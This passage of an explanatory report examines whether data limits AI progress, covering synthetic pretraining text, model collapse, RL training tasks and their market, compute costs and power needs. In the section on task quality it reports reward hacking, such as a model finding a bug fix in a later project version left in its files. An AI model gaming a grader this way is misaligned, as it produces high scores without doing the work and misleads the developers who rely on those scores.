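The simplest method is rewriting, in which a developer gives a language model a web page with an instruction such as "turn this into a tutorial" and adds the result to the training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used four formats: tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, and maths problems with worked solutions. A faithful rewrite adds no facts to those on the page, though a model trained on the rewrites may learn a fact better from several versions of it. Anything new comes from the rewriting model, which may explain a term from its own knowledge or make something up.

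A model can also write textbooks and exercises from scratch. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this in which a model with 7 billion parameters wrote chapters on topics set by keywords drawn at random from web pages. Chapters written this way may explain their subjects more clearly than the web does, but they cannot contain facts the model never learned or worked out, and they include its mistakes.

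In the third method, a model generates many answers to a problem and a program keeps those that pass a check. The program can run code against tests or compare a maths answer with a known solution. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) gives the example of STaR, which keeps only the chains of reasoning that prove correct. The check identifies which attempts are right, and this is information the model did not already have. The method adds no new information if every attempt fails or if there is no reliable check.

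Finally, a small model can train on a larger one's output, which researchers call distillation. Orca, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on explanations generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. The larger model's output may contain information the smaller one lacks, so distillation is a good way to catch up. It helps much less in training the most capable model so far, because the developer has no better model to copy.

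These methods overlap. Rewriting is partly distillation if the model that rewrites the text is more capable than the model being trained. An improvement may then come from the rewriting model's knowledge instead of from the original text.

### Model collapse

Synthetic text also enters training data by accident, because people publish it on the web and developers collect it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, warned that models trained on their predecessors' output would gradually lose information about the original data, a process they call model collapse. Rare material is lost first. Suppose a fact appears in one passage in a million. A model that has learned the data perfectly and writes a million passages has a 37% chance of never mentioning it, and a successor trained only on those passages cannot recover it.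 The models' own errors also build up from one generation to the next.

They tested this on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. For each block of 64 tokens in the dataset, the model then generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. The next model trained on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. They ran the whole sequence five times. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance got only slightly worse.

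Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that in reality, synthetic text does not replace the old data. They trained a series of small language models from scratch, beginning with 470 million tokens of children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the earlier text or was added to it. For a model with 9 million parameters, the loss started at 1.82. It rose to 2.39 by the fourth round and 2.91 by the tenth when the new text replaced the old, but fell to 1.74 by the fourth when the earlier text was kept. The larger volume of data did not by itself explain this improvement, because the loss still rose to 2.18 when the team replaced the data with a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated one.

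They explain the difference with a simple linear model. When each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When the data accumulates, round n supplies only 1/n of the total and adds 1/n² as much squared error as the first round. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to about 1.64, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its first-round level however many rounds follow.

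Replacement did more harm when the same small model generated text with less randomness, raising the loss to 5.82 by the fourth round instead of 2.39. Shumailov's team had generated text by searching for the most probable continuations, which also removes unusual material and probably made their result worse. Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly in a test with image models trained on faces, and details such as glasses became rarer.

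Accumulating text is much closer to what developers do in practice than replacing it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a review of 28 papers on collapse, point out that developers already hold copies of the web from before it contained much AI text. The closest match to practice may be a variant in which all the text is kept but each model trains on only part of it. The error seems to level off in this case too, though nobody has proved that it must. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect some rare material to disappear but do not know how much.

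According to the same review, however, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues hold that collapse persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Part of the dispute is about definitions, since Dohmatob's team counts a lasting loss of performance as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team counts only error that keeps growing. The theoretical results also depend heavily on their assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models training on accumulating data can stay accurate even as the real share approaches zero, but it also constructs cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) traces collapse to unstable sources, and finds that a model can safely train on purely synthetic data from another model if that other model is anchored to stable data. Deliberate rewriting nearly meets this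 condition because every document starts from a human-written page.

### Which mixtures work best

Kang and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, rewritten text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these. The best mixtures contained about 30% rewritten text. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the gain probably came from cleaning up bad pages, which a developer can also do by filtering.

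Niklaus and colleagues trained models on rewritten text and on DCLM, a carefully filtered web dataset, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Models trained on DCLM scored 13.8, and those trained on the best mixtures, which were 60% to 80% synthetic, scored 16.8. That synthetic share is about twice what Kang's team recommends, and the choice of test seems to explain much of the difference. Kang's team measured how well models predict human-written text. Niklaus's benchmarks consist largely of questions, and training on pages rewritten as questions and answers gives a model practice at that format. The models trained on rewritten text did better on reading comprehension and factual knowledge but worse on some tests of common sense.

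Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on the test within a single study, *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. For general web text, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP, where their fitted law levels off. The best share levels off at 77% for question answering and reaches 100% for maths and code. The rewriter had trained on specialised maths and code that the web sample lacked, so the maths and code result looks like distillation.

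A bigger rewriter helps only up to a point. In Kang's experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better and was sometimes worse. Niklaus's team found no consistent gain above 1 billion. The threshold depends on the task, since *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model produced nothing useful. The variety of the text may matter more than the rewriter's knowledge. If knowledge provided most of the benefit, much larger rewriters should have done better. Niklaus's team also got its best results from a model that followed instructions loosely, while one that followed them more closely began thousands of its documents the same way.

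Most of these experiments had plenty of human text, so their results can help a developer choose how much synthetic text to use, but they do not show how much it would help once the human text had run out. Roberts and colleagues tested that case using only 5 billion tokens of web text. They trained a rewriter on those tokens, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best result from repeating the original text. Since the rewriter had seen no other text, the originals must have contained more information than ordinary training had extracted.

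Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, measured how much more models gain from rewritten text than from repeated text. They gave models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends, and used a generator to rewrite it. Whenever a model's progress stalled, they retrained the generator to produce material the model had not yet learned, while penalising it for departing from the source. The rewritten text replaced 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as simple repetition did. The generator began as a model already trained on other text, so some outside knowledge may have entered the rewrites despite the penalty.

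In *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), a study of how models acquire new facts, the benefit of training on generated documents flattened as their number grew. The benefit of generated questions began to flatten at 350 million tokens, and using a generator with 70 billion parameters did not prevent this.

### What developers disclose

Developers already routinely train models on synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues report that Nvidia rewrote two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset, and that Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and other recent models were trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Phi-4's developers credit textbook-style data with improving its reasoning but, according to Kang and colleagues, acknowledge weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts. Meta used synthetic data to train Llama 3.1 on long documents, tool use and languages other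 than English.

Smaller developers use AI models to rewrite low-quality text for training. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes ELMOD, a German-language model for phones, whose developers used the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to turn 84 billion tokens of low-grade German web pages into 73 billion tokens of textbook and blog prose. A model trained only on the rewrites matched models trained on higher-quality original pages.

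All these developers release their models for download, so their figures are a poor guide to what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. The amounts are also small, since two trillion tokens is less than half a percent of the indexed web.

### The cost of generating the data

Roberts and colleagues count the compute for a training run that includes rewriting as

**C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D**

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens usually takes 6ND FLOP. If a share R of those tokens are rewrites by a model with N_r parameters, the rewriter uses about 2N_r FLOP to read each original token and another 2N_r to write its replacement. The extra compute, as a fraction of training compute, is therefore two thirds of R × N_r/N. It comes to 1.6% for the paper's largest model, with 22 billion parameters, a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and a 32% share of rewrites. It would be 67% if the rewriter were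 as large as the new model and rewrote everything.

In its 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI considered a more ambitious use, in which a model trains on data from a weaker one and still reaches the quality that human text would have given. Suppose the weaker model has N parameters and the new model uses ten times its training compute. By the Chinchilla rule, the new model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × √10 × N, or about 19N, FLOP per token.

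The generator normally needs 2N FLOP to write a token. Earlier work by Epoch AI found that letting a model reason step by step used ten times as much inference compute and improved the answers as much as ten times the training compute would have. With this method, each token takes 20N FLOP to write. Generating the data thus takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total compute needed.

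This calculation assumes that all the data is synthetic and that developers discard none of it and use each token in only one training run. Discarding nine out of ten answers would multiply the compute needed for generation by ten, while using the same dataset for several models would spread that compute across them. The most doubtful assumption is that longer reasoning can substitute for more training. Longer reasoning helps with a maths problem but cannot supply facts about an event missing from the model's training data. Epoch AI also expects the benefit to level off once inference uses 10 to 100 times the usual compute. If the substitution did hold for a new model with 100 times the generator's compute, the same formula would put the compute for generation at 3.3 times that for training.

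The table converts these compute requirements into chips and power for the run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which trains on as many tokens as the indexed web holds. It counts chips in Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI assumes that each H100 achieves about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training and draws 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment. The rows for rewriting use speeds that Niklaus and colleagues report for existing datasets.

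| Task | H100s running for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 1,700 | 3 megawatts |
| Rewriting with a 70-billion-parameter model | 50,000 | 85 megawatts |
| Generating with step-by-step reasoning | 3 million | 5 gigawatts |
| Training on the result | 3 million | 5 gigawatts |

Rewriting the whole web therefore takes little compute compared with training on it. The figure for step-by-step generation is probably too low, because it was calculated as if chips worked as efficiently when generating text as when training. In both rewriting projects, each chip did about a tenth as much arithmetic per second as Epoch AI assumes for training, because generating one token at a time leaves processors waiting for data from memory. At that rate, step-by-step generation would occupy about 30 million H100s for a year, though chips draw less power while waiting.

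### How much further the text would go

If rewrites make up 32% of the training text, the share that worked best for general web text, a developer gets about 1.5 times as much training text from the same human text. That is enough for a balanced training run with about 2.2 times as much compute. If the gains over repetition that Yu and Xiong found hold, the run could use 12 to 27 times as much. With training compute growing fivefold a year, text would run out between six months and two years later than it otherwise would. At the higher estimate, runs could reach around 10³⁰ FLOP, several times Epoch AI's projection for 2030, but that estimate is based on experiments with no more than 4 billion tokens of human text.

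Rewriting may also recover some of the web pages that developers discard. In one of Niklaus's experiments, training on equal parts good pages and rewritten poor ones gave a score of 13.0, compared with 11.8 for good pages alone. Rewriting good pages instead gave 14.3, so poor pages are useful to rewrite, but less so than good ones.

For growth beyond that, developers would need something like Epoch AI's scheme to work repeatedly, with each new model writing the data for the next. If it does, the shortage of text would no longer limit growth, but each training run would require more compute. Needing twice as much compute for every run would delay progress by about five months at the recent rate of growth. If generating text is as inefficient as in the rewriting projects, each run would need about eleven times as much compute, and the delay would be about a year and a half.

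## Reinforcement learning and the supply of training tasks

Critics soon questioned Cotra's assumption that suitable data and training environments would exist by the time people could afford the computation. The fullest exchange took place in 2021 and 2022, in the comments on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which responded to AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of the forecast.

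### The early dispute over data

A commenter called greghb, who had worked on tests of language ability, argued that GPT-3's developers had been lucky. People had already written an enormous amount of text, so predicting the next word was an obvious way to turn computing power into ability. If that approach reached a limit, nobody knew what to train on instead. Researchers also had no good measure of general language ability, so they could not train for it directly.

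The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that companies could buy data. A company spending $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build environments and collect data. He argued that this had to work for only one transformative task, and that general intelligence does not require much data because people learn from very little.

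In greghb's view, most datasets looked easy to buy because researchers had so far made the easy ones. The human example did not show that data would be easy to get either, because evolution had already shaped the brain before birth, while Bio Anchors assumed ordinary neural networks.

Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most of this and called the point "one of the most compelling objections to Bio Anchors". He doubted that many separate tasks could each transform the world, given how rare such transformations have been. He kept his forecast anyway because he again expected people to remove whatever limit replaced compute. Developers could record researchers and contractors at work or, using a lot of compute, let AIs compete in simulated worlds like those Cotra had pictured.

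Kokotajlo was right about the cost of training environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups for Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They put OpenAI's research compute for 2026 at about $19 billion. Comparing Anthropic's figure with OpenAI's gives about one dollar on environments for every nineteen on compute, while Kokotajlo had allowed one for every ten.

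Text prediction also went much further than greghb expected. But the worry about scoring has held up well, because developers now find it easier to pay for tasks than to make sure a high score means good work.

### How a model learns from a score

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. For example, if the task is to fix a bug in a software project, the model works in a copy of the project with tools to edit and run the code, and the grader is a set of tests that the repaired code must pass. Other tasks use copies of commercial software, such as an imitation of Airbnb's website in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

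Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a common method that compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The steps are:

1. The grader gives the two correct attempts a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0. The mean is 0.25.
2. The algorithm subtracts the mean from each score, which leaves 0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one.
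3. It divides by the standard deviation of the scores, 0.43, to get 1.73 and −0.58. These numbers are the attempts' advantages.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the correct attempts become more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A task is therefore useful only while the model passes some attempts and fails others. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73% with a 2% pass rate, but less than 0.1% with a pass rate of one in 100,000.

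### From a stock of text to a supply of tasks

One task can generate a great deal of training material. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, assumes 64 attempts at a task and 500,000 tokens per attempt, or 32 million tokens. A million such tasks would yield 32 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-V4's developers used to train it. The model being trained writes all of this text, as it does when developers filter synthetic text, and the new information comes from the grader.

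Unlike text, tasks run out as the model learns to solve them reliably. Khatri's team dropped a problem for good once the model solved it 90% of the time, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested moving on at around 70%. As a model improves, it outgrows the easy tasks but also begins to solve some that were previously too hard to learn from. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of harder tasks.

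They also need variety, as He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found by varying the number of environments, tasks and attempts separately. They counted environments as different only if their tools, rules or graders differed. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted it with **L = K × D^(−α) + L∞**, where D is the quantity that grows, K is a constant and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. These are the results for a model with 8 billion parameters on maths and code, with the effect of each exponent worked out:

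| What grows | Exponent α | Cut in removable loss from doubling it | Growth needed to halve removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% | 550 times |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and field tested. When there were few environments, adding tasks hardly helped. In fields other than maths and code, most of the benefit came from new "worlds", such as an unfamiliar software project or website, rather than from new rules within the same one.

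He and colleagues estimate that with ten times the compute, a developer should use about 2.2 times as many environments and 1.9 times as many tasks. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same increase in compute requires 3.2 times as much text, so demand for environments may grow more slowly than demand for text did. But the largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and the team claims to have established only the order of the exponents, not their exact values.

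AI models can build some of the environments. He et al. found that training began to deteriorate at about nine synthetic environments per real one, but with synthetic attempts it began to deteriorate at only 1.4 per real one. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of synthetic training environments from none to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gains from adding environments level off quickly unless the new ones differ from the old ones.

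### What more RL compute buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how RL performance grows with compute. They fitted the pass rate on problems held back from training with an S-shaped curve:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)**

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, a run that uses three times C_mid gets 90% of the gain, and one that uses ten times C_mid gets 99%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The best training method had a ceiling of 61%.

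That ceiling applies to one model trained repeatedly on one set of about 53,000 maths problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers also raised it, and a larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the RL compute. The ceiling is poor evidence of a general limit on RL, but it is a reason to improve the method, enlarge the model or buy new tasks.

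A plateau is also hard to predict from early training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of their runs. One levels off, while the other rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute. The two were often almost indistinguishable until the team continued training to step 350. A run on maths alone then followed the curve that keeps rising more closely, while a run on maths and code began to flatten.

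The gains from RL also depend on what the model learned beforehand. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could control all the data. They pretrained models on human games, then used RL on puzzles with known solutions. Models with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL and also improved faster during it. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same dependence on pretraining. A shortage of text would therefore also reduce the gains from RL.

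Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the most pessimistic reading of the evidence in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). He compared two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised its score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Early increases in RL added little to total training compute because RL began as a tiny part of it. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

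Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these slopes come from a few points on charts with most of the numbers missing from the compute axis. It adds that better methods can steepen the slope, and that the best method in Khatri's study had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Ord's calculation is a reasonable warning against extrapolating the early gains, but the millionfold figure is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

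### Whether RL adds abilities

Training tasks can replace human text more fully if RL teaches a model new abilities. If RL only makes the model more reliable at things it can already do, human text still limits its abilities. Researchers test whether RL adds abilities using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises the first view, that pretraining already gives correct reasoning some probability and RL turns rare successes into reliable ones. A model after RL usually solves more problems than the original when each gets only a few attempts, but the original often catches up when both get many. Cheng's team mostly found this pattern in mathematics, where the model after RL did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts.

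On a planning task at which the original model rarely succeeded, by contrast, RL on maths problems raised the single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also classified the strategies in 3,840 answers from the model after RL. About 13% used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though it might have appeared if the original model had given more answers. They show mathematically that shifting probability among existing strategies can produce gains of this kind without adding new strategies.

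In Shen's chess experiments, RL on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

The difference between the two views matters less for a forecast than it might seem, because a large enough improvement in reliability is, for practical purposes, a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is of little use unless someone can recognise the right answer, whereas one that solves it half the time is useful. Repeating the process on slightly harder tasks could extend a model's abilities well beyond where they started. RL cannot easily improve a success rate that starts near zero, however, so developers still need text or demonstrations to get a model started in an unfamiliar field.

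### One bit per attempt

RL also provides far less information per unit of computation than text prediction. Ord's earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), compares the two. Late in pretraining, the next token in a passage gives a model about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail result in RL gives at most one bit for the whole attempt. For a 10,000-token attempt, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than pretraining. For a million-token attempt, it is 3 million times less.

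A model graded only pass or fail gets at most one bit of information per attempt, and only when it passes half the time. For a pass rate p, the expected information is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1%. At that rate, being told the right answer would give the model 6.6 bits. Dwarkesh Patel, who made this calculation on his podcast's website, concludes that RL is informative only near the end of training, when the model is already fairly good.

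These figures are upper limits, and the bits are not equally valuable. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that RL often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. It argues that this happens because every bit from RL concerns success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting a web page does not. RL can therefore make a small, precise change to a capable model but could not teach a model a language from scratch. RL's inefficiency also does not explain Ord's shallow slope, because if RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply.

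Longer tasks make the inefficiency worse. If a model works on a project for a month and is graded only on whether it succeeded, it gets one bit of feedback from a month of computation. Cotra's effective horizon length represents this inefficiency. Graders that reward partial progress would help. A study by He and colleagues found that scoring intermediate steps made each attempt worth 1.4 to 2.1 times as much.

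### The market for tasks

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling environments in early 2026. Copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Barber and Denain heard of copies of complex products such as Slack selling for about $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, so $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

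Suppose a laboratory spends 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as all of Grok 4's training, on RL for a model with 100 billion active parameters. Generating a token takes two FLOP per parameter and training on it takes six more, so the run covers about 600 trillion tokens. If each round of attempts at a task uses 32 million tokens and each task is used for five rounds, the run needs about 4 million tasks. These would cost between $0.8 billion and $8 billion, so the budget Anthropic reportedly discussed would cover them only near the bottom of the price range. If each attempt were ten times as long, the run would need about 400,000 tasks.

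Mechanize argues that laboratories should pay for good tasks because bad ones waste computation. It estimates that each attempt at a task costs $7.50, at $15 per million tokens. Using a task once takes 64 attempts and costs $480, so using it five times costs $2,400, more than the price of most tasks. This estimate comes from a company that sells tasks, and it depends heavily on the cost of an attempt. At $1 per attempt, the total would be $320.

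Companies also pay experts to demonstrate their work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Project Mercury, which reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, the host says that one supplier's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months.

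Such growth suggests that money can expand the supply quickly, as Kokotajlo expected, but quality is harder to scale. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, and one complained of many buggy, useless copies of websites. Their greatest concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the fix in a later version of the project left in the files. Preventing this takes many rounds of testing.

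### Work that is hard to score

Even when a model passes tests without cheating, the tests can confirm that its program works but not that another engineer will be able to maintain it. SemiAnalysis reported in June 2025 that RL had worked best in fields with a clear definition of success, such as mathematics and code, and that reasoning models had been hard to improve in other fields.

Developers could avoid much of this problem if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work, but the evidence is mixed. Cheng's team trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma, on the same maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse. Adding programming tasks improved Qwen's programming but not all of its other skills. Patel notes that models can excel in programming competitions and still leave foreseeable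 bugs in a codebase. He suggests that RL rewards shortcuts that suit a type of problem as much as it rewards good general judgement.

Where answers can be checked almost perfectly, models have gone far beyond reproducing human writing. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community confirmed it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

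Little is publicly known about how the models behind these proofs were trained. Laboratories have used RL on maths problems since o1, but pretraining, long reasoning and, in Alpöge's case, human guidance also contributed, and it is not known how much each mattered. The proofs are strong evidence that existing human knowledge does not limit what AI can do in a field with a reliable checker. That evidence does not extend to tasks such as running a company or choosing the next experiment, where a grader may have to wait months for a result and still be unable to tell good judgement from luck.

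### Would data stop AI from speeding up its own progress?

The forecasts of 2020 and 2021 gave little attention to AI that does AI research. In September 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined whether limits on data could prevent a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster using existing data centres. It concluded that these limits would slow the process but not stop it.

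Forethought divides the future into three phases, in which AI first matches people at AI research, then rapidly improves AI software, and finally learns the other jobs in the economy. It concedes that data could significantly delay the first phase. Plenty of code is available for training, but few records show how a researcher decides what is worth trying. If RL continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to build tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

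In the second phase, Forethought expects AI to reach a "human-quality ceiling". Developers have so far improved training data by filtering out bad text, paying experts and building tasks from software that people wrote. These methods all rely on existing human skill. To go further, AI must produce demonstrations and tasks better than any that people have made. This will be harder, though RL already does it in some areas. Forethought notes that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling, so if progress in those fields has not slowed, the ceiling probably has little effect.

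It also expects a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand current AI methods because people have written millions of pages about them. When AI invents a new method, no such literature exists, and a few AI-written papers will not be enough to teach a model that needs many examples to learn anything. AI could write the missing literature, but doing so would take resources.

Forethought thinks progress would still accelerate because both handicaps apply about equally at every step. Suppose successive improvements of equal size would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and so on, each two thirds as long as the one before. If every step took 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 8 months. Progress would still accelerate, but the whole series would take 54 months instead of 36. Forethought would be surprised if data made this phase take more than twice as long.

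The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the handicap staying constant. If the handicap grew by half at each step, the same improvements would take 12 months each and progress would not accelerate. This could happen if better research became steadily harder to check. Forethought relies on people often being able to set and verify a problem more easily than they can solve it. That holds for proofs and many programs, but less clearly for research judgement, and no measurement yet shows which way the handicap would move. Forethought also sets aside the separate question of whether software can keep improving without more compute.

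The third phase depends on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. A transformative model needs 660 billion years in the middle of Cotra's medium-horizon range. The 300 years are enough only if AI first discovers a way of learning about as efficient as a person's. Forethought expects this, arguing that a learning method developed on digital tasks should transfer to real ones even though a trained model often does not. For example, the same algorithm mastered both chess and Go.

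Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks that developers have mainly broadened and improved the data. Forethought admits that the past trend is unclear. It makes a fairly strong case that data will not stop an acceleration already under way, but its prediction that AI would then automate most work in competitive industries within a year is much weaker, because that also requires companies to hand over records of their work.

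### From text to inference

RL shifts a developer's needs from text towards inference, because the model has to generate every attempt it learns from. In Khatri's experiments, some chips only generated attempts while others updated the model. Generation also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed and RL only 5% to 20%, so the same number of FLOP takes roughly twice as many chip-hours in RL.

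RL's share of training compute has grown quickly. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Ord reads a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as showing that xAI used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor disclosed using more compute for RL on its coding model Composer 1.5 than for pretraining the base model.

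Demand for inference continues after training. Ord found that one early reasoning model productively used about 30 times as many tokens per answer as the model it probably came from, and that most of its improvement depended on the extra tokens. A developer pays for those tokens every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, reaching 27% on a difficult maths test took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. But developers keep giving new models longer tasks, and each attempt uses chips and electricity.

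## Electricity and grid connections

All the chips in a training run draw electricity at once, so a developer needs a site with enough power at every moment, as well as enough energy over a year. Power is measured in watts. A gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy.

### From chips to gigawatts

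The power a training run needs is the number of chips multiplied by the power per chip, including each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the data center. An Nvidia H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI assumed 1,700 watts per H100 to include ordinary processors, networking, cooling and power distribution. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of that generation, on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, the run needed 27 megawatts (MW), about as much as 23,000 American households use.

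Epoch AI then projected the power needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030:

| What changes between Llama 3.1 405B and 2030 | Effect on power |
|---|---|
| Training compute grows from 4 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5,000 times more |
| Chips do 28% more work per watt each year | 4 times less |
| Developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic | 2 times less |
| Runs grow from 72 days to about 216 | 3 times less |

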